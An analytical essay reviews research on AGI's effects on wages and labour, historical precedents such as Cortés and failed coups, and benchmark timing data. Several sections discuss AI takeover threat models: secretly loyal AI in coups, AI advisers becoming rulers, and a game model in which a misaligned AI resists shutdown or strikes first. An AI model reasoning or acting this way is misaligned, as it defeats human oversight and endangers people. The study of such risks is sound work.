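Most economists do not expect AGI, which is a main reason why forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary so much, according to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, instead takes AGI as his starting point. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work done is

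$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the human labour, $Q$ is the computing, and $\alpha$ is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. The formula adds the two because an employer can use either.

"Every kind" includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work such as therapy. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. Some patients might still insist on a human therapist, but his model accounts for this only by increasing the amount of computing needed to do the work.

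He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. Other work, such as hospitality and crafts, is "supplementary", because the economy can grow without more of it. A fixed number of people could never do enough bottleneck work for a growing economy, so computers eventually do all kinds of it, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

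In the long run the wage for a skill is at most

$$W = A \times \text{CEU}$$

where CEU, the skill's "compute-equivalent units", is the computing needed to replace a worker at the most computationally demanding task that the skill covers, and $A$ is what one unit of computing can produce. This is the bookkeeper's ceiling again, without the checking cost. It also applies to work that computers never take over. If receptionists cost more than the computing that could replace them, hotels would switch to the computing.

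Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. If $H$ is the computing equivalent of all human labour, labour's share of income is at most $H/(Q+H)$, which approaches zero as computing capacity $Q$ grows. The decline could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at $10^{21}$ operations per second and gives $10^{15}$ as the low end for one brain. Computing would then have to grow about 8,000-fold to match eight billion people, at which point the limit on labour's share would be half. But if a copy needed only $10^{12}$ operations per second, as the lowest estimate for GPT-5 suggests, eightfold growth would be enough.

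Restrepo also proves that workers' total earnings are at least as high as they were before AGI. He argues that some workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, such a move can't raise total output, so these workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone. The proof covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose badly. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AGI economy for it.

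### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. They divide work into very small tasks of differing complexity, and assume that machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. In their model, the economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Machines and people are equally productive at any task that both can do.

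One of their examples has ten times as much capital (machines, computers and so on) as labour. Their formulas give these results, with the wage before any automation set at 1.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
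| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, automation makes workers richer until most tasks are automated, because machines are plentiful and people become more valuable at the tasks that only they can do. But as those tasks run out, workers crowd into the few that remain, and the wage falls by about 85% while machines take over only another 8% of the tasks. The wage is lowest when people can still do 9% of the tasks better than any machine. Rising wages over the past two centuries are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising, because wages in the model rise until shortly before they collapse.

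The two models are compatible. In the table, the wage ends where it began, at the level people would earn with no machines, and Restrepo's model guarantees workers no more than that. People today are near the middle of the table, not at the top, where there are no machines. A group that moved to a zone without AGI would need machines to live as well as they do now, and they would have to pay what those machines could earn in the AGI economy.

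In reality people also build more machines, which pushes wages up again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four versions. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If they take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy later grows by 18% a year. If they take over everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

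Nine years would be a long time to wait for a recovery. The simulations also treat all workers and owners as one household, which receives income from capital when its wages fall. Someone with no savings would face the collapse in wages without that income.

### Comparative advantage and bottlenecks

Economists often reply to fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early 19th century. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so both sides gain if people specialise in the tasks where that lead is smallest.

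Suppose a copy can process ten invoices or write ten reports an hour, while a person can process five invoices or write one report. The person should process invoices. But if a copy costs $2 an hour to run, it can process an invoice for 20 cents, so the person can earn no more than $1 an hour. If the copy could instead earn $500 an hour on other work, each invoice it processed would cost $50 in lost earnings, and the person could earn up to $250 an hour, provided customers were willing to pay that much. Comparative advantage ensures that the person has something useful to do, but the work may not pay enough to live on. If the AI is equal to the person at every task, neither has a comparative advantage, and the person can earn only what a copy costs to run.

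The reply therefore works while computing is scarce and has much better uses than replacing people. Restrepo argues that this can't keep any essential work exclusively human forever. If AI did some essential work and people did the rest, AI's output would keep growing while people's stayed the same, and the economy would eventually gain by using some computing for the human part too. He adds that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. The AIs are like a large country trading with a small one, which may produce both goods and set their prices.

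Another reply is that some essential tasks will always need people. Korinek and Suh agree that wages can then rise forever, but only if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough. In their simulations, if the remaining human tasks shrink by no more than 9% a year, wages eventually grow twice as fast as those tasks shrink. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. In a version where a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation and an endless supply of human tasks.

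Whether such tasks exist depends partly on what "equal" means. If AI equals people at most cognitive tasks, people still have the remaining cognitive tasks and much physical work, which may be enough to keep wages high. An AI that equals people at every task would leave them only the jobs that society chooses to reserve for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But somebody would have to enforce that choice, because employers could save money by ignoring it.

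### From income to power

Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed". He is writing about meaning and purpose, but his observation also applies to workers' bargaining power. Strikes work because employers need the strikers' labor, and workers would lose that leverage if copies could replace them by the next morning.

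Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from data centres, it would have less reason to do so, and it might treat its citizens as some oil-rich governments treat theirs. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each firm or ministry might replace people simply because AI was cheaper, and one that refused might lose ground to its competitors.

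Citizens could still vote to tax the owners of computers and share out the money, and Restrepo suggests universal income or treating computing as a public resource. Pensioners already keep an income and political influence without working, but they live in countries whose governments need workers, and their children are often among those workers. If hardly anyone's labour mattered, people would lose the protection of being needed, and nobody knows how well their democratic rights would hold up without it.

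Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Amodei, they warn that a leader could seize power by replacing officials and soldiers, who might refuse to take part, with obedient AI. They add that these systems might be loyal to the leader personally. Someone could also secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves before an army or a government adopts them. Neither plan requires AI to be better than the officials and soldiers it replaces. They also warn that a small group might have sole access to exceptional abilities in areas such as cyberattack and weapons design, but this would require AI beyond human level.

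An AI that equals people only at computer work could replace censors and intelligence analysts long before it could replace the troops outside a parliament. A leader would therefore need either capable robots or human soldiers willing to obey. An obvious defence is to make military and government AI refuse illegal orders and have several independent bodies check that it does. But this makes the copies less obedient to their commanders, so people must agree beforehand on when an AI may refuse.

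Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of this way of thinking about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took many years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar time to adapt to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power. An AI may be able to do a banker's job, but it has no power over money until someone gives it access to the accounts, and people can limit that access. They expect much human work to shift towards directing and supervising AI.

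This is a strong objection to any forecast that jumps from a test score to mass unemployment or a takeover. It is weaker against Kulveit and his colleagues, who worry about power that people hand over voluntarily. Slow adoption would also delay the wage ceiling and give governments time to respond, but it wouldn't remove the ceiling. The comparison with electricity may understate the speed of adoption, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electric motors, while an AI equal to an office worker could use the email account and software of the worker it replaced. Today's AI systems have uneven abilities, so they fit the electricity comparison better.

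### Young workers and remote work

So far, AI has spread quickly without putting large numbers of people out of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that nearly half of US workers have adopted it. They found no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees of US firms. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

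Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others ($1 - 0.89/1.10$). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them.

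This is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to equal junior but not senior staff. However, a wage ceiling should also push down pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries, so the pay finding neither refutes nor supports the models.

The gap is also less certain than it appears from the single figure. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points once Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a large government survey. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused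 the gap.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, suggest that working from home may be the main cause of the relative decline in junior hiring. Junior staff are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly away from colleagues, so employers have less reason to hire them. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work and AI exposure, each considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out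 that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their payroll data and got a different result. Accounting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15, and when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split routine office tasks into separate digital pieces, which made them easier to automate.

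Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to the gap's continued growth as a reason to think AI may be a cause. But if employers permanently cut junior hiring in 2022 because of remote work, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years, until everyone hired before the cut had turned 26. The gap's growth up to the middle of 2026 therefore fits both explanations. If the gap is still widening at the end of 2027, a single shift to remote work will be a much weaker explanation.

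## What history shows about conflict between human equals

People have often taken things from one another by force, and the winners were seldom much cleverer than the losers. The economic models leave this out, because in them AI takes people's work only by being cheaper. The task-performance argument is reassuring only if one more human-level mind cannot threaten humanity. One way to test that assumption is to look at what individuals and small groups have done to others of equal ability, since people are the only human-level agents with a long record.

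### Conquest by a few

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who thought nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined.

| Commander | Own force | Opponent | Local help | Epidemic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first | Aztec Empire, several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Smallpox during the war | Took the capital in two years |
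| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at first | Inca Empire, larger still | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Smallpox before he arrived | Spanish control, complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Local rivals of those states | None | Held major ports, but not empires |

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons alone explain these results. He argues that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would probably not have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro's strategy closely resembled Cortés's. Each man took an emperor hostage, which the emperor's followers had not expected.

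Replying under the post, Matthew Barnett drew on books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann to argue that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause of the conquests, which was European diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people did have immunity, Europeans conquered little until the late 19th century.

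Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would have outnumbered the Spaniards by about 1,000 to one. He added that Albuquerque won without any epidemic. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90% of its people can hardly organise a defence. In Mexico, most of the deaths came in the decades after the conquest, so the 90% figure overstates how much disease helped Cortés. But disease did kill the new Aztec emperor and many others in the middle of the war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explains that reading more history did not change his overall view.

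Local allies seem to me at least as important as disease. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, little more than 1% of his army. One could describe the war as an uprising by the Aztecs' enemies that the Spaniards joined, helped to lead and then took over. Spaniards wrote most of the surviving accounts, so these may understate the allies' part. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that those writers wanted to present the conquest as a just war. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

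Kokotajlo plausibly infers from these alliances that an AI takeover need not look like a war between people and robots. People with AI advisers might defeat other people and then find that the advisers had become the real rulers.

He denies picking convenient cases, noting that he predicted a third one would exist before he had heard of Albuquerque. Even so, he was looking for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose army Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513. The three cases refute the claim that a small group of human equals can never conquer a large one, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

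### Power through obedience

Dictators have done far more harm than Cortés, almost all of it through other people. Germany's president appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in 1933, and two months later an intimidated parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. Millions of people then carried out his orders. A human-level mind can therefore cause tens of millions of deaths if enough people obey it.

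A ruler whose orders people ignore has little power. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded most of the armed men in the country, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Soldiers often wait to see which side others will join, so a plotter has to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

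An AI would begin with no soldiers, but so did many people who later commanded armies. Like them, it would have to persuade, pay or deceive people, unless it or its owner could replace soldiers and officials with other AIs.

### Groups that sought mass death

Conquerors want living subjects, unlike people who want to kill on a vast scale, whose aims vary. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, provoking a global war and causing human extinction, and many dangerous people have only one of these aims. For example, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude in *Existential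 Terrorism* that several violent groups have shown an interest in threatening humanity's survival or future, but their ambition has far exceeded their capability.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war, made the best-documented attempt at mass killing by such a group. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, great wealth, university-trained scientists and its own laboratories. Its legal status as a religion made the police reluctant to investigate it. Its members spent years trying to make biological and chemical weapons. The biological programme failed, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts. The chemical programme produced a nerve agent, which members released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

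The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, but it lacked practical experience, and no one could safely tell its leader, Shoko Asahara, that a plan was bad. Its leaders expected a police raid, so they attacked in a hurry with poor-quality sarin and crude methods.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied these difficulties with the help of former insiders. The first edition of their report described an often bumbling group that succeeded through persistence, according to Fox News' *Terror cult's persistence key to WMD attack*. Terrorists need time for trial and error, and each trial brings risk.

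The 13 deaths in the cult's most notorious attack understate how close it came to a much worse result, because it acted in haste. Still, the toll can be read as reassuring, since the cult had thousands of human equals and ample money. An AI equal to a good scientist in every relevant field might avoid some of the cult's mistakes, and it would not need to recruit scientists who might leave or inform on it. It would still need physical labor, materials and repeated trials, which people could notice, and the cult's experience suggests that intelligence was not what the cult lacked most.

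### How few have tried

One participant in the discussion of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that history offers little reassurance, because almost no "ambitious intelligent charismatic methodical humans" have patiently tried to kill everyone. Another replies that plenty of such people have tried to wipe out some part of humanity and very few succeeded, but a third finds it more worrying that any did.

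The small number of attempts limits what anyone can infer. Suppose five capable people had seriously tried to kill everyone, each with a 45% chance of success. All five would still fail about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Five failures are therefore weak evidence that the task is nearly impossible. The fact that none of the known groups came anywhere near succeeding is better evidence.

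The historical record is also a biased sample of these cases. Conquerors become famous because they won, so histories of conquest make success look easier than it was. Attempts to destroy humanity can be recorded only if they fail, since a success would leave nobody to write about it, so the record would contain only failures whether the danger had been small or large.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* draws a more hopeful conclusion from human behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that had learned to imitate humans would very likely do neither. This argument is reasonable for an AI that imitates humans faithfully, but it relies on the AI sharing human motives as well as human ability, and a misaligned AI might not share them. If people are mostly harmless because they rarely want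 mass death, we can infer little from their harmlessness about an equally able AI with different motives.

### Why equals mostly trade

Thomas Hobbes thought that equality made people more dangerous to one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. He also argued that people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, and concluded that they fight unless fear of a common power restrains them.

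Most people live peacefully among millions of equals. The law punishes thieves, victims and their friends may retaliate, and people gain more by buying from a baker than by robbing him. These protections work best between people who expect to meet again and have something to lose.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein ask whether such protections could work between people and misaligned AI. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a war.

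Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong aims will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. The AI then has a reason to resist everyone who might help its owner. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which "attack" means trying to permanently disempower the other side. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down.

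| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | Each side gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the other side holds back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

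A right not to be deleted might not help either. Obedience would be worthwhile for the AI only if humans left it more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000 themselves. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and the AI would know this.

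### Contracts instead of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. This would allow ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In their numerical example, each deal is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than it could by attacking. They don't expect the two sides to sign an enforceable peace treaty, because the losers of a war probably couldn't sue the winners.

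This leaves out the chance that trade will stop. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that isn't always enough. If trade has a probability $q$ of ending after each deal, its expected value to each side is

$$V = \frac{3}{q}$$

and this exceeds 5,000 only if $q$ is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance per year that trade ends. An AI that thought people more likely than that to cancel its rights would expect to gain more by attacking first, however many deals were possible in principle. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say of their own, and more valuable deals would make peace sturdier. But the incentive to keep trading does depend on both sides expecting trade to last.

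Each side also has to trust the other. If humans are about to attack, the AI does better by attacking too, and the same is true the other way round. With the payoffs above, trading is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will trade is greater than

$$p = \frac{1{,}000}{V - 4{,}000}$$

A probability above 10% is enough if $V$ is 14,000, but it has to be above 91% if $V$ is only 5,100. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, because giving something up then would be a sign that people intend to cooperate.

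They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

### If one side keeps growing

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources from war, on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. Such a bargain between equals may not survive if one of them grows stronger.

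Suppose the AI's chance of winning later rises to 90%. It can now expect 72% from war and humans only 8%, so it could demand a new division that leaves them little more than 8%. Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while their chances were still even, and the AI, knowing this, would have a reason to strike first. An AI's promise never to use its future strength would be hard to believe. The Spaniards broke their treaties with the Aztecs' enemies once they no longer needed help.

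Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer or if an AI can win a war with almost no losses. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for either to happen, because even a victor loses whatever the war destroys, and because people could still do work that isn't worth the AI's time. The second reason is weaker, because running another copy of the AI may eventually cost less than feeding a person.

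One proposal for preserving the balance would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. AIs that broke these rules would lose money or rights. Humans could also invest in ways to deter war, such as an imperfect off switch or the ability to cripple the production of advanced chips. These measures would work best while AIs were still weak enough for courts and regulators to enforce them.

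Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights would at worst delay a war. That follows only if war is nearly certain without those rights. If people could otherwise have kept the AI under control, letting it own property might create a new danger. Even a delay could be harmful, because the AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to win.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Cortés could be in only one place at a time. When he left the Aztec capital to fight Narváez, the men who stayed soon faced a revolt, and his conquest nearly failed. A commander who could be copied would have led both forces. Human tyrants also die, and their movements often end with them, but an AI with many copies would survive the loss of one.

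People also share the same biological vulnerabilities. Anyone who starts a pandemic or a nuclear war risks dying in it, along with their family, which deters even many ruthless people. An AI cannot catch a disease or starve. The closest historical parallel may therefore be the smallpox epidemics, which struck one side of a conflict much harder than the other. Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should think less about the conquistadors' cunning and more about engineered disease.

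An AI's dependence on people is a more reassuring difference, at least for now. A dictator needs soldiers, but he can feed himself and hold a gun. An AI without robots needs people to repair its power lines, make its chips and carry out almost anything it plans in the physical world. It would therefore have more reason than a human rebel to keep its human partners alive until it could replace them.

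## Measured performance and speed against people

When Logos01 made the task-performance argument in 2011, nobody could check its claim about speed, because no AI could do much of the work people are paid to do. Researchers have since timed people on well over a thousand tasks and given AI systems the same work. Most of them cared more about quality than speed, so the evidence on speed is scattered and some of it has to be inferred.

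### Office work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, has some of the best data on quality and speed together. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations done mostly on computers, in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI's product with the human one, both unlabelled.

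Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of these tasks. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. The professionals who judged the work agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and others in their occupation checked these times. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times as fast. It cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $361 for the professional.

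Patwardhan and colleagues call these ratios "naive" because an employer can't use the product without checking it. Checking took a professional 109 minutes on average, and if the product isn't good enough, the professional still has to do the task. If $H$ is the human time, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the checking time and $w$ the model's win rate, using the model speeds up the work by a factor of

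$$S = \frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

For GPT-5 this ratio is $404/(4.5 + 109 + 246)$, or 1.12. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the ratio rises to 1.39. GPT-4o was even faster than GPT-5, at 327 times human speed, but it won so rarely that trying it first made the job take longer.

If the model always did as well as the professional ($w = 1$), the formula gives an office that works only 3.6 times as fast, because almost all the remaining time would go on checking. Someone watching the office might therefore underestimate the AI's speed and think it nearly human. Checking only slows down people who care about mistakes. A fraudster who sends out thousands of letters could skip it and get a speedup much closer to 90 times.

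The naive ratio counts GPT-5's full speed advantage even on tasks where its product was worse. The other ratio omits the time a supervisor would spend checking a person's work and is calculated as if that work were always acceptable. Neither includes the harm from disastrous errors, although judges rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

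Models also won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, so the speed ratio for the tasks where GPT-5 was equal is probably below 90, but it is unlikely to be near 1. Even if GPT-5 took its full four and a half minutes on a one-hour task, it would be 13 times as fast as the professional.

The requests were clearer than many that people get at work. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. A person with a year in the job already knows much of this. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests because it had trouble working out what the task required.

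### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues), also from October 2025, reported a much lower success rate. The researchers gathered 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in areas such as game development, architecture, product design and video. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken more than 100 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and they agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

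The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. The projects' greater length doesn't seem to explain the difference from GDPval. If doubling a task's length halved the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure), going from GDPval's median of 5 hours to 11.5 hours would lower a success rate of 47.6% only to about 28%.

The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web, while freelancers also produce animations, floor plans and edited audio. Even their own selection leaves out work that involves talking to other people or waiting for results. A model that equals a professional at writing reports may therefore fall far short of a freelancer who has to deliver a whole project.

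These scores are more than a year old, and several generations of models have appeared since, so 2.5% doesn't show what current systems can do. The index also measures only whether the AI finished the project, not how long it took. Speed hardly matters for the projects the agents failed, since a client can't use a bad floor plan.

### When people get more time

In 2024 METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents could write and test ideas far faster than people, but people made better use of extra time.

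Whether those agents equaled the experts therefore depended on the deadline. An employer who needed the work in two hours would have preferred the AI, because its speed made up for its weaker judgement, but would have preferred the person if the work could take a week.

METR now includes problems from RE-Bench in a larger collection, and recent models succeed at much longer tasks than the 2024 agents did, but the weakness in judgement remains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also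 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement is harder to train than coding or maths because a computer can't check it, and it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is best known for its "time horizon", which people often mistake for a measure of speed or of how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at the figure, mostly for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity:

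1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours.
2. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task.
3. It fits a curve to the results, showing how the agent's probability of success falls as the human time rises.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

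One can write the curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ measures how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

The formula for an agent's time horizon does not include how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need ten minutes or a whole afternoon for a task that takes people two hours. A longer horizon means the agent can do harder tasks, at least to the extent that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI.

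A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. If $k$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, as in the freelance example above. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks, 95% of 50-minute tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks. The value of $k$ varies between models, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% one, and more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without reviewing it.

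The success rate is also an average, so an agent may be more likely to succeed at some tasks of a given length than at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again after a failure would therefore have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

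### What the horizons show

METR's estimates of time horizons have grown quickly. They rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

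To estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent often fails. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, one lucky success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Estimates below 16 hours are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

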